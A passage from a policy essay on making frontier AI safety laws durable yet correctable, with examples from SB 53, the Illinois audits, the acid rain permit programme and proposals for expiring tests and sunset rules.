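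A frontier safety law could easily resemble the Medicare act, because developers would pay from the first day while the main benefit would be a disaster that doesn't happen. Drafters can look for benefits that arrive sooner. An agency that turned incident reports into usable warnings would give hospitals and banks a reason to defend the reporting rules. The Illinois audits will create auditors who depend on them for income, and companies that have paid for audits won't want competitors to avoid the cost.

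This also explains a weakness of laws like SB 53. The leading developers already did much of what SB 53 required, so they have spent little extra to comply and would lose little if it were no longer in force.

Patashnik's cases are American and mostly date from the 1970s to the 1990s. Airline deregulation didn't need an agency to keep setting fares, whereas AI rules need inspectors every year. AI companies also change faster than airlines did, so a firm that supports a rule in 2026 may oppose it once its models, owners or competitors have changed.

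### Rules that are hard to correct

The features that protect good rules also protect bad ones. For example, auditors who earn money from a test will defend it just as readily if it is useless.

America's programme against acid rain, another of the reforms Patashnik studied, shows how this can happen. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and let companies trade permits to emit it. The programme cut pollution at a lower cost than expected. Researchers later found that the pollution did far more damage to health than Congress had assumed, which justified a tighter cap. But the law gave the environmental agency no power to lower the cap, according to a 2013 history of the programme by the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins. The agency tried in 2005 to reach the same goal under a different part of the law, and a court rejected the attempt in 2008. The fixed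 cap had made the programme stable, but it was now too high and only Congress could change it.

AI policy will face this problem much sooner, because a number in a law, such as a compute threshold, can become outdated in a year. The most promising solution is to make some parts of the law harder to change than others. Provisions that age slowly, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the power to demand information, belong in the statute without an expiry date. An agency should be able to revise compute thresholds and lists of tests, and each test could expire after two years unless the agency renews it.

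If a test expired and the agency had no replacement, the underlying duty would still apply, and developers would have to show in some other way that their models were safe. For future models, Anthropic's new policy already relies on safety arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, so an outside body would have to judge the arguments. That would give the body considerable power, and a government could weaken the law just by appointing people who accepted every argument.

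Legislators can't remove the risk of making a mistaken rule, but they can choose who has to act for a rule to change. A rule that would mostly waste money if mistaken should lapse unless officials renew it. If a rule's absence could allow irreversible harm, it should stay in force until officials publish their evidence and repeal it. Restrictions on a model that might help someone build a biological weapon fall into the second group, even though some will turn out to have been unnecessary.
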